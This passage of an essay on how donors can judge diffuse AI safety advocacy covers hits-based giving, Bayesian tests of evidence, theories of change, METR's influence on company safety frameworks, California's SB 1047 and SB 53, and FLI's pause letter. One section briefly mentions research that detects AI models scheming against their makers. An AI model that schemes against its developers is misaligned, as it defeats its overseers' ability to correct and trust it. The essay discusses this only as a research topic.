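Bad measures can also change what advocates do. Teles complained of "vanity metrics" such as downloads, page impressions and retweets, which funders collect because they want some sign of progress in the time between a report and a new law. The 2011 article warns that foundations afraid of unmeasurable work will settle for small, safe changes. It also describes a magazine's fellowship for young writers that regularly lost its staff to more prominent organisations. The fellowship was meant to do this, but a funder who measured staff retention would have counted it as a failure.

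Teles and Schmitt suggest that funders spread their bets. A foundation should support many organisations and strategies, expect much of the effort to come to nothing, and judge all its grants together over the longest period it can. They also suggest judging advocates rather than individual acts of advocacy, based on an organisation's strategic capacity, meaning its ability to notice changes in politics, understand its opponents and adapt.

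Holden Karnofsky (2016) made a similar case for philanthropy as a whole in *Hits-based giving*, which explained why Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. Suppose one grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and another has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. On average each prevents 500, so a funder who cares about the average has no reason to prefer the safe one. A few enormous successes, or "hits", can make up for many failures.

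Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation, Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill, and the American conservative legal movement, whose history Teles had written. Karnofsky says none had strong evidence behind it at the start, and a rule requiring such evidence would probably have excluded them all. He concedes in a footnote that these stories may suffer from survivorship bias. Nobody has counted the similar gambles that failed, so although the examples show that a bold grant can succeed, they can't be used to estimate how often such grants do.

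### How far the premises hold

These are good reasons to distrust quick results, but some changes in norms become visible within a few years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began to fund groups that pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* (2025), over 2,700 companies have promised to stop, and the changes improve the lives of more than 250 million birds a year. Karnofsky was more cautious in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), estimating that companies had kept about half of the promises, or perhaps more. The promises are a proxy and could have been empty, but observers could check whether the companies kept them.

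A funder could track a campaign to make AI companies publish their failed safety tests, first by the companies' promises and then by the tests they publish. A campaign to make engineers take safety more seriously would be harder to track. The claim that "nobody can measure it in time" is therefore true of only some diffuse work, and a funder has to ask which kind an applicant is proposing.

Crude measures do push people towards worse work, for the reasons Goodhart and Campbell gave. But a funder who gives up measuring still has to choose what to fund, and other ways of choosing have their own biases. Teles and Schmitt warn that advocates judge their rivals too harshly and their friends too kindly, and that all of them have strong incentives to exaggerate their own importance.

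In 2016, Karnofsky admitted that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, which greatly raised the risk of bias. Many Open Philanthropy staff had friends in the effective altruism movement, and he lived in a house with some. Open Philanthropy tried to limit the risk by telling its decision-makers about these connections and asking staff without them for their opinion. But Karnofsky rejected a rule against friends advising or applying, because a few exceptional projects might account for most of the good a funder does, and friends might suggest them.

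That is an advantage of trusting people one knows, but it also rewards applicants for being well connected, just as counting downloads rewards them for being popular. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how much those relationships mattered.

### What it means when no results appear

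The fourth step holds only if a successful project would have been as likely as a useless one to show no results. The chance that a successful project shows none depends on where someone looked for them.

Imagine a think tank that runs workshops for the officials who approve AI systems for government use. A donor thinks there is a 0.50 probability that the workshops have changed how these officials work. Let d be the probability that a test finds signs of a change if the workshops did have an effect, and f the probability that it finds such signs if they did not. If the test finds nothing, a donor who started with probability p should move to

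p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The donor could try three tests, with these invented numbers:

| Test | d | f | Donor's probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search newspapers for an article that credits the workshops | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Telephone ten of the officials and ask what they do differently | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Compare the officials' written decisions from before and after the workshops | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

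Newspapers hardly ever report on training for officials, so a lack of coverage takes only one percentage point off the donor's confidence that the workshops worked. Defenders of the workshops would be right to disregard it. But if the workshops had changed how officials work, the officials' written decisions would very probably show it. If an evaluator reads the decisions and sees no difference, the donor should conclude that the workshops probably failed.

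Waiting for a victory in Teles's game is another weak test. If the donor starts with a probability of 0.50 that an advocate has a bullet ready, and an advocate without one can never win, three years without a victory lower that probability only to 0.49. The donor would learn much more by asking to see the bullet. A group that hopes to pass a law when an opportunity arises should already have a draft, and a lawyer can say whether the draft would work. Teles therefore seems too pessimistic in telling Firetail that evaluators cannot assess this kind of preparation.

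Weak tests can also add up. Finding nothing in ten independent tests, each as weak as the newspaper search, would lower the donor's probability from 0.50 to about 0.40. But searches of ten newspapers would not be independent tests, just as the newsletter editor's ten quotations were not independent.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher Matthew Brewer (2024) discusses the sciences of the distant past, where most traces have disappeared. Researchers in these fields still treat missing evidence as a sign that something did not happen. Brewer defends the practice because it leads researchers to investigate their other assumptions, such as whether a trace would have survived.

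Funders can do this too. If the think tank explains that officials never admit to taking outside advice, the donor can check whether the same officials have credited anyone else. The explanation looks weak if they have thanked three other organisations by name, but if they have never thanked anybody, the donor can learn almost nothing from their silence about the think tank.

Worley accepts that it is rational for people who see no sign of impact to suspect that they have none. The post's evidence against that suspicion is that Worley knows people who nearly gave up, recovered and went on to do visible good. These cases show that the suspicion is sometimes wrong. But Worley could recognise them only because their later work was visible, and people who rightly left for something more useful would be easy to overlook.

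### Why credit and funding do not follow

Even if a lack of visible influence were no evidence against a campaign, the donor would still have only the base rate of success to go on, and for advocacy that rate is low. Teles and Schmitt write that even the best designed and funded campaigns "usually fail to achieve even the more modest of their goals". If one campaign in ten succeeds, and a donor learns nothing about a particular campaign, its chance of having succeeded is still one in ten. The other nine could also claim that their influence might be invisible, so the claim doesn't help the donor choose among them.

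Credit and funding also need different justifications. A funder can sensibly pay for a project with a 10 per cent chance of success, but should not record a success if the project ends with no visible result. Teles and Schmitt say that no advocacy victory is the work of one organisation, although many will claim to have been decisive. They want evaluators to look for benefits a group has created for others, such as the magazine's departing writers, and to stop it from taking credit for other people's work or for good luck. In 2023 Teles added that people almost always read too much into political success, since a terrible strategy can win through luck.

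A hits-based funder does not need evidence that each grant has worked, but does need some hits it can recognise. If a funder makes 100 of Karnofsky's risky grants, at $1 million each, and 10 per cent succeed, they prevent 50,000 deaths, as many as the safe grants would have. If only 2 per cent succeed, they prevent 10,000, a fifth as many as the safe grants.

Ten risky grants without a hit would not settle which rate is right. That would happen about 35 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 82 per cent of the time at the lower one. A hundred grants without a hit would be much more informative, because that would happen about once in 38,000 times at the higher rate and 13 per cent of the time at the lower one. So a funder can be patient with a single grant and still find out whether the whole approach is failing. This works only if someone can tell a hit from a failure, because if every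 success is invisible, 10 hits in 100 grants look the same as none.

In December 2016, Wildeford offered $1,500 in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* for a study to count the hits. Coefficient Giving's 2025 account of its approach still gives no hit rate, but it names three hits. The first is David Baker's protein design laboratory, which Coefficient Giving began to support on a large scale in 2017 and whose work won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The other two are the campaigns to allow more housing in American cities and to help caged hens. Outsiders can see the results of all three, and none was an AI safety project.

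Coefficient Giving also names disappointments, such as the advocacy on pandemic preparedness that it funded after COVID-19. Most of the government spending the advocates wanted never came. They may have shifted the debate in ways that will matter later, but the funder still counts the work as a disappointment. It says it tries to fund only groups with "clear goals and legible outputs", and that it turns a project down if it is unsure what success would look like. The organisation that has done most to promote hits-based giving in AI safety therefore rejects the fifth step.

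### Unseen effects can be harmful

The argument also assumes that unseen influence is good. Karnofsky's doubts about AI safety work make this hard to take for granted. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether the odds of doing good were more like 60 to 40 or 51 to 49, he said "worse than 51/49" for work that aims to improve the very long-run future.

One example was research that tries to detect whether an AI is scheming against its makers. It might work, but it might also draw people away from a better method, give companies a false sense of security, or help someone with bad intentions control a powerful system. Karnofsky added that a safety researcher could do harm just by annoying the wrong person. Solving a legible problem may also do harm, according to Dai's argument, by bringing forward the release of an AI that still has illegible ones.

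Suppose that a project's unseen effect is equally large whether it is good or bad, say 100 units of benefit or 100 units of harm, and that the chance of benefit is 51 per cent. Its average effect is

0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2

A donor who counts the unseen effect as a benefit of 100 units overstates it by a factor of fifty. If the possible harm is slightly larger, at 110 units, the average falls to about −3 and the donor should not want the project.

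Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Karnofsky, found these odds too gloomy. He thought it strange that doubling every kind of safety work could have only a 51 per cent chance of improving things. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would be higher, because the mistakes of different projects partly cancel out. If 100 independent projects of equal size each have a 51 per cent chance of doing good, the chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones is still only about 54 per cent. With 10,000 such projects, it is about 98 per cent. This is a good reason to support the field as a whole, which Karnofsky still thinks is a great cause to work in, but it is little reason to support any one project.

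Karnofsky's doubt applies to easily measured work too, so it gives donors no reason to prefer videos with view counts to quiet conversations with officials. No evaluation can show how a workshop will affect the next billion years, but evaluators can examine effects of smaller scope, for which Karnofsky accepted that 60 to 40 is more reasonable. They can find out whether the officials became more careful or merely more confident, which at least removes one way for the workshop to do harm unnoticed.

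### Evidence that suits diffuse work

Teles called the 2011 article "more of a shield than a sword". Teles and Schmitt wanted to protect advocates from donors who demanded proof in advance that the work would succeed within two or three years. A donor can drop that demand and still ask for evidence once the work is under way. Teles told Firetail, "I'm not a complete measurement nihilist", and said that an organisation should measure whatever its own theory of change depends on. But Teles feared that such measures turn into an audit once donors look at them. Donors could reduce that risk by asking what an organisation has learned and changed, and by not tying the size of the next grant to the results.

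The 2011 article suggests several alternatives to looking at downloads. Staff at many conservative foundations spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote, and learned more from it than from reports that grantees produced only for the evaluation. Funders can ask people in the same policy area whom they listen to and whom officials take seriously, as long as they allow for friendships and rivalries. They can check whether an organisation has changed its tactics when the old ones stopped working. They can also ask how it plans to protect a victory, because a law may unravel after it passes, as the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 did over the following years.

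Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who combines information from official figures, trusted insiders and known liars, and they say the evaluator matters more than the method. This may be the weakest part of their case, because a confident evaluator with good contacts can be wrong for years without finding out. Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and then tracks the results, which gives it a way to notice when their judgment is wrong.

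How much evidence a donor should insist on depends on how bad it is to fund a useless project compared with missing a good one. A donor could fairly ask the think tank to list the officials who attended its workshops, say which of their decisions ought to look different, and let someone outside the think tank read those decisions. The think tank would not have to prove that its workshops will prevent a disaster, or produce a new law within three years.

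## Stated theories of change and claims about norms and rules

A think tank that lists the officials it trained, and says which of their decisions should be different as a result, has written most of a theory of change. Many projects already have a document called a theory of change, but it is often a row of boxes joined by arrows, leading from "we hold workshops" to "AI is safer", and is of very little use to a donor.

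### What a usable theory of change contains

A small institute that spends two years urging AI companies to publish the safety tests their models fail might tell donors, "We are building a culture of openness about AI failures." It could then cite an increase in publication as evidence that the culture is growing and a decrease as evidence that more work is needed, so neither result would count against its claim.

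The same institute could say that by the end of 2028 at least three of the five largest AI companies will routinely publish failed tests, and that the first will do so because its safety staff used the institute's reporting template to persuade their managers. It could then set out the steps:

| Step | Assumption | Trace it should leave | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the five companies study the template | They have time for outside proposals | Replies with comments on the draft | June 2027 |
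| One company tries it internally | Staff can do this without a director's approval | An internal report with the template's headings | December 2027 |
| That company publishes a report | Managers expect little embarrassment | A public report using the template's definitions | June 2028 |
| Two rivals follow | They would rather match the report than exploit it | Reports that cite the first company's or copy its definitions | December 2028 |

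The institute should also name rival explanations for why companies might publish, such as a new law that forces them to or a leak that embarrasses them into it. If the law were the cause, companies would publish shortly before its deadline and use its definitions rather than the template's. The institute should write this down in 2027, which would take an afternoon, because by 2029 the people involved will tend to remember events in ways that suit them.

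Carol Weiss, an American scholar of evaluation, made the case for this approach in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995). Weiss argued that every social programme rests on a theory of how and why it will work, even if nobody has stated it, and that evaluators should state the theory and check each step in it, a method called theory-based evaluation. One of Weiss's examples was a programme in which teachers visit pupils at home to improve their schoolwork. The visits might help because teachers learn about a pupil's circumstances and teach differently, or because parents take more interest in homework. If marks don't improve, evaluators cannot tell from the marks alone whether the teachers skipped the visits, learned nothing from them, or learned something that made no difference in class.

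The right response depends on which failure occurred. If nobody at the five companies opened the template, the institute's theory was never tested, and better introductions might help. If staff used it for a year and managers refused to publish, the assumption about embarrassment was wrong, and sending out more copies would waste money.

John Mayne, formerly of Canada's Office of the Auditor General, developed a related method called contribution analysis for programmes that are one of many influences on an outcome. The evaluator writes down the theory of change and its risks, gathers existing evidence, and assembles a "contribution story". A sceptic then looks for the story's weakest points, and the evaluator collects new evidence on those points and revises the story. According to Mayne, it is reasonable to conclude that a programme contributed if its theory is plausible, its staff did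 what they planned, the expected results appeared in order, and the evaluator has accounted for the other influences.

That conclusion is weaker than a finding of counterfactual impact. If three groups each persuade the same minister, all three have contributed, but the minister would have made the same decision had any one of them been absent. Contribution analysis is therefore good at identifying projects that had no effect, but less good at estimating how much difference the others made.

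### Four tests for a trace

Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted them by how certain they are to appear if the claim is true and how likely they are to appear if it is false. This gives four named kinds of test, each of which is a likelihood ratio. In the table, which uses illustrative numbers, a donor starts with a probability of 0.30 that the institute persuaded the first company.

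| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Donor's probability if the trace turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A true claim has to jump through the hoop. If the template persuaded the company, somebody there almost certainly received it. Suppose the donor finds that nobody did. The chance of finding no trace is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false, so the new probability is

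(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.015 / 0.365 ≈ 0.04

A smoking gun would be an email in which a safety researcher asks a manager to adopt "the institute's template, because it answers the lawyers' objections". Most true claims of influence leave nothing so convenient, but a false one hardly ever would:

(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.090 / 0.104 ≈ 0.87

Grant reports tend to present passed hoop tests as smoking-gun evidence. For example, "We met the company's safety team four times" passes a hoop test. It rules out the worst case but raises the donor's probability only to 0.45, because companies meet many people whose advice they ignore.

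Donors should also consider how many steps the plan depends on. If each of the four steps in the institute's plan has a probability of 0.80, given that the previous step happened, the probability that all four happen is 0.80⁴, or about 0.41. Convincing evidence for the first step doesn't make up for having only a guess about the third.

### METR and the first company policies

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Until December 2023 it was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Its best-known claim to diffuse influence concerns frontier safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that the organisation introduced the concept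 in 2023.

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out a theory of change in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It proposed that a developer should specify what level of capability it could handle safely, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, companies would gain experience in following them, and regulators could eventually draw on that experience and hire the people who had it. The theory has steps and a rough date, but it doesn't specify what observable evidence it should leave, and people can argue at length about what counts as "reasonably strong".

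Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its policy, although the policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the ARC Evals page appeared. Anthropic made that statement in its announcement. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as designed in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies, according to remarks published by Anthropic.

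Anthropic's credit to ARC Evals is strong evidence that ARC Evals influenced it, because a company has little reason to share credit for a policy it is proud of. But people thank those they know more readily, and Holden Karnofsky helped ARC Evals with the framing of its page and later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also credits government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US in the same sentence.

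The evidence of influence is weaker for OpenAI. In October 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing a "Preparedness Framework". It already knew of Responsible Scaling Policies, because it explained that it had avoided that name on the grounds that capabilities can jump without any increase in scale. It added that its existing joint safety board with Microsoft, which had reviewed GPT-4, had some of the same features. When the framework came out in December, OpenAI (2023) presented it as a way of meeting voluntary commitments from July of that year, and recognised unnamed "other organizations" for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. That recognition is weak evidence of influence, because a company might be polite about its rivals' policies whether or not they had influenced it.

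There is better evidence of METR's influence at Google DeepMind. In the acknowledgements of the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company thanks METR for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling". A footnote on the same subject cites a British government paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, in that order. METR still appears in the corresponding footnote of the third version.

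That British paper is part of the main rival explanation, which is that companies were responding to government requests and summits. UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* says that companies published their policies on 27 October 2023 because the Technology Secretary had asked them to the month before. The request covered nine areas, including responsible capability scaling, according to UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). OpenAI's announcement is dated the day before the deadline, and Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024, days before the next summit, in Seoul. Summit dates explain the timing of both at least as well as anything METR did.

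METR may also have had some of its influence through the British government's request. ARC Evals noted in September 2023 that the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had already spoken about responsible scaling, and that it had been consulting "several parties" about it. The request was part of METR's influence if British officials got the idea from ARC Evals, but it is a competing explanation if they developed the idea themselves. Emails and drafts from the summer of 2023 could settle this, and METR or the officials could publish them. Until then, donors should not credit METR with the request.

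In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the original sixteen already had detailed policies. The promise gave the claim that a norm was spreading a test it could fail, because signatories were supposed to publish by the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. It also lists IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI on its own devices. The norm took hold among the leading American developers and unevenly elsewhere.

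California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Anthropic (2026) says that voluntary policies like its own helped to inform these rules and New York's RAISE Act. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund go further in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, and call the company frameworks a foundation for all three. They are not praising their own work, but they do not show how the ideas reached the legislators.

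The Californian legislature, which made the decision in question, gives better evidence in the findings at the start of SB 53. It notes there that major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, and cites the uneven quality of their reporting as a reason to make it compulsory. This connects the companies' practice with the law, but METR's share of the credit also depends on every earlier link. Suppose a donor is 80 per cent sure that the companies' frameworks got their form from METR, and 70 per cent sure that the laws got theirs from the frameworks. The donor should then be about 56 per cent sure that the form of the laws traces back to METR. Some kind of published policy would probably have appeared without METR, because governments were already pressing companies for safety policies in 2023, but it might not have tied particular capabilities to particular safeguards.

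### Whether the norm lasted

A norm is less valuable if companies drop it when it becomes expensive. The 2023 page from ARC Evals makes it easier to judge whether they would, because it lists what a good policy should contain: limits on capability, protections, evaluation, a response if the limits are passed, and accountability. The "response" item covers whether the developer is prepared to pause.

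Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund are milder. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they point out that the earlier policy contained an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar safeguards.

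ARC Evals, now METR, had anticipated this problem. Its 2023 page allowed a developer to continue scaling if other companies posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted the alternatives, as long as it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy keeps some of that openness by requiring regular Risk Reports, in which the company can say that the risk from the whole industry is too high even as it continues. A defender of METR could fairly call this the exception METR had described, but it is still a loss, because a limit that companies can exceed when their competitors do doesn't restrain them in a race.

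Evaluation and accountability have fared better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes examining a private version of Anthropic's August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models that July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ARC Evals had hoped in 2023 for this kind of outside criticism.

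METR has good evidence that leading companies now publish how they test for dangerous capabilities, but poor evidence that they have bound themselves to halt development. In December 2025, METR found that eight of twelve companies had policies setting conditions for a halt. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Repeating the count in December 2027 would test whether these commitments hold, and a fall to three would show that the worry was justified.

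### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 was a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers who spent over $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It is an open question whether the defeat of SB 1047 helped SB 53 become law.

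People who lose a political fight often say that they moved the debate, so the claim deserves suspicion. But in this case both sides made forecasts at the time. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprinted many of them, and the policy analyst Anton Leicht added gloomier ones in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*.

| Who | Forecast after the veto | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | The coalition's work would continue to bear fruit | Too vague to fail |
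| Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill | Effective regulation was on the "immediate horizon" | A narrower law within a year |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | Anthropic would seek a consensus the next year | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 |
| Samuel Hammond, economist | The next bill would be far worse for industry | SB 53 was lighter than SB 1047 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | California would probably regulate uses of AI instead of models | SB 53 covers model developers, though the state also regulated companion chatbots |
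| Anton Leicht | Thresholds based on computing power might be politically damaged | SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations |

The optimists' predictions about California were more accurate. Leicht also expected the veto to give cover to governments that preferred not to act. Anthropic's complaint in 2026 that safety had gained little traction in Washington is consistent with that prediction, but the 2024 presidential election explains the lack of traction at least as well as the veto does.

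A correct forecast that a law would come does not show that SB 1047 brought it about. A donor also needs evidence linking SB 1047 to the later law, SB 53, and there are several links. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of SB 1047's three co-sponsoring organisations also sponsored SB 53. Both bills require developers to publish safety plans, and both protect whistleblowers and propose a public computing cluster. The claim of influence would be much weaker without this overlap, but Wiener would probably have reused his own material in any later bill. If the chance of such an overlap is 0.95 with real influence and 0.60 without it, finding the overlap raises the probability of influence from 0.30 to only about 0.40.

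The evidence of influence is stronger for the route through the governor's office. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help California develop guardrails. Their working group reported in June 2025 and favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener amended SB 53 the following month to match, and the law's findings cite the group. Each step is publicly documented, and legislative history rarely provides stronger evidence than this.

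SB 53 keeps the fault that Newsom named when he vetoed SB 1047, contrary to one popular account of Wiener's changes. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Wiener instead dropped the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the compulsory outside audits. After the veto, the analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, suggested that its supporters break it into smaller pieces, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, which is roughly what they did.

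None of this shows that SB 1047 got California a law sooner. Newsom might have signed a modest transparency bill in 2024, in which case SB 1047 delayed the law by a year. By 2025 most large developers were already publishing frameworks, so a law requiring them was easy to accept. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without first losing a bill of its own, although its drafters could learn from the Californian fight. An interviewer could ask Newsom's former staff what they would have accepted in 2024. For now, the evidence strongly supports the claim that SB 1047 shaped the text of SB 53, but has little bearing on whether it hastened a law.

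### Trials with entrepreneurs

Writing out a theory takes time, so it matters whether people who do it make better decisions. The best experiments on this question come from business. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues, in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both had ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. The trainers taught start-ups in one group to state a theory of why their ideas would work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. They left the other group to follow its intuitions.

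Over about a year, the start-ups with the scientific training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were no more likely to drop out in the early stages. In 2024 an overlapping team, Camuffo and colleagues, pooled four trials with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London, and did find that trained entrepreneurs were more likely to abandon their idea. Trained entrepreneurs also tended to make a few radical changes of direction, while others made none or kept changing. The pool includes the original 116 firms, so it is not a fully independent replication.

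Both groups got the same hours of training, so extra attention cannot explain the difference. The result is encouraging for donors, who rarely see a diffuse project conclude that its idea was wrong. But the entrepreneurs learned both to state their theories and to test them, and writing a theory of change in a grant application without returning to it covers only the first step. They could also ask customers within days, while the institute with the template may wait two years for an answer.

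Incentives also differ, because an entrepreneur who gives up a bad idea saves money and can start on a better one, while a charity director who does so may have to dismiss the staff. Donors who want honest tests could promise a few months of funding to any team that stops because its theory failed. They could also run their own trial by offering this training to a random half of their small grantees and recording which projects change course.

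### Changing the plan without losing the test

Teles and Schmitt regard an advocate's plans as loose guides, and they are right that good advocates change them. An institute would be foolish to keep trying to win over a company's safety team after the company had dissolved the team. A donor can allow for such changes by asking advocates to date and explain each revision, keep the old version available, and still state what would count against the new one.

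A month after publishing its page on responsible scaling, ARC Evals edited a paragraph because readers worried that it was offering voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. It dated the change, explained it in a footnote and linked to the original version, so critics can still judge it by the original wording.

Anthropic has revised its policy far more often. It keeps a public log of the versions, some with the changes marked, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Such changes can be hard to judge. In an October 2024 entry, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the miss and explained that rushed tests are worse, and the new deadline can also be missed, but relaxing a target just after missing it still looks like an immunising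 move.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy with an account of what it had hoped the policy would achieve: forcing itself to build better safeguards, setting off a "race to the top" among companies, creating agreement about risks, and working with governments by the time the hardest safeguards were needed. Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked. The third mostly had not, because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. The account is unusually frank, but it was written in 2026 about hopes from 2023, and a statement from the time would be better evidence. Anthropic did record its hope of being copied at the time, writing in its 2023 announcement that it wanted to inspire other companies and policymakers.

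Anthropic's newer safety goals are easier to check. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for breaking the company's own safeguards that would match everything outside participants in its bug bounty had found. The goal had a target date of 1 January 2027, a stated confidence level ("moderate") and a way of judging success, and Anthropic reports that it finished in October 2026. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious research projects, and Anthropic declared it achieved within about six weeks and replaced it with more detailed goals. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets these goals and judges its own progress, so a good record partly reflects how hard the goals were.

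A donor reading such a log should count how many expectations came true before anyone revised them, and note whether the revisions made the claims easier or harder to check. Suppose that in June 2028 no company has published a failed test. The institute might then write that managers feared lawsuits more than embarrassment, and that it will now seek legal protection for companies that publish, with a clause drafted by December. If it instead writes that companies have begun to "engage more openly with failure", it has replaced a checkable prediction with a claim too vague for anyone to verify.

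## Predictions made in advance and claims about public debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the best-known open letter about AI. The letter asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. By 5 May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

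No company paused. Six months later, FLI's president described the letter as an overwhelming success.

### What the pause letter was for

Whether the letter succeeded depends on FLI's aim, which FLI described differently at different times. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI wrote that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. It also mentioned a more diffuse aim, which was to help "channel the political will" for the letter's other proposals, such as tracking large pools of computing power. FLI admitted that these would take longer than six months. The page is dated 31 March 2023, but FLI called it a live document, so some of the wording may be later.

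On 22 September, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, gave a different account to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of looking like Luddites, and that the key goal had been to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He said he had never expected an immediate pause. The same day, in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, called a coming British summit the best bet for "slowing down" AI, which Axios described as "a subtle reframing" of the original goal.

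A sceptic would say that FLI changed its goal after the pause did not happen, while a defender would say that it publicly asked for more than it privately expected, as campaigners often do. A trade union that demands a 10 per cent pay rise and settles for 4 per cent has not necessarily changed its goal.

Some evidence from the time supports the defender. One commenter on a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who had seen the letter being prepared, hoped it would create common knowledge that many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4, which is close to what Tegmark said in September. Mowshowitz thought the pause mattered almost entirely for its symbolic value and the precedent it would set, because companies could keep gathering data and improving their methods for six months, then train a model nearly as powerful as the one they would have had anyway. Many signatories did not expect a pause.

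Other evidence suggests that FLI did want the pause itself. Mowshowitz understood the plan as first getting the labs to pause, then using the time to agree on safety rules, and then building regulation on that agreement. In a podcast recorded a few hours before the release, Tegmark presented a coordinated pause as the only chance of making the necessary changes, and thought that enough public pressure could slow the race.

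The two accounts can both be true, because people can hope for something they do not expect. Starting a conversation also seems to have been a real aim, since someone close to the letter described it at the time. But FLI put the pause first on its own page, and Tegmark put the conversation first only after six months without a pause. The evidence doesn't show whether he had always ranked the goals that way or came to do so later.

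### What one dated forecast would have settled

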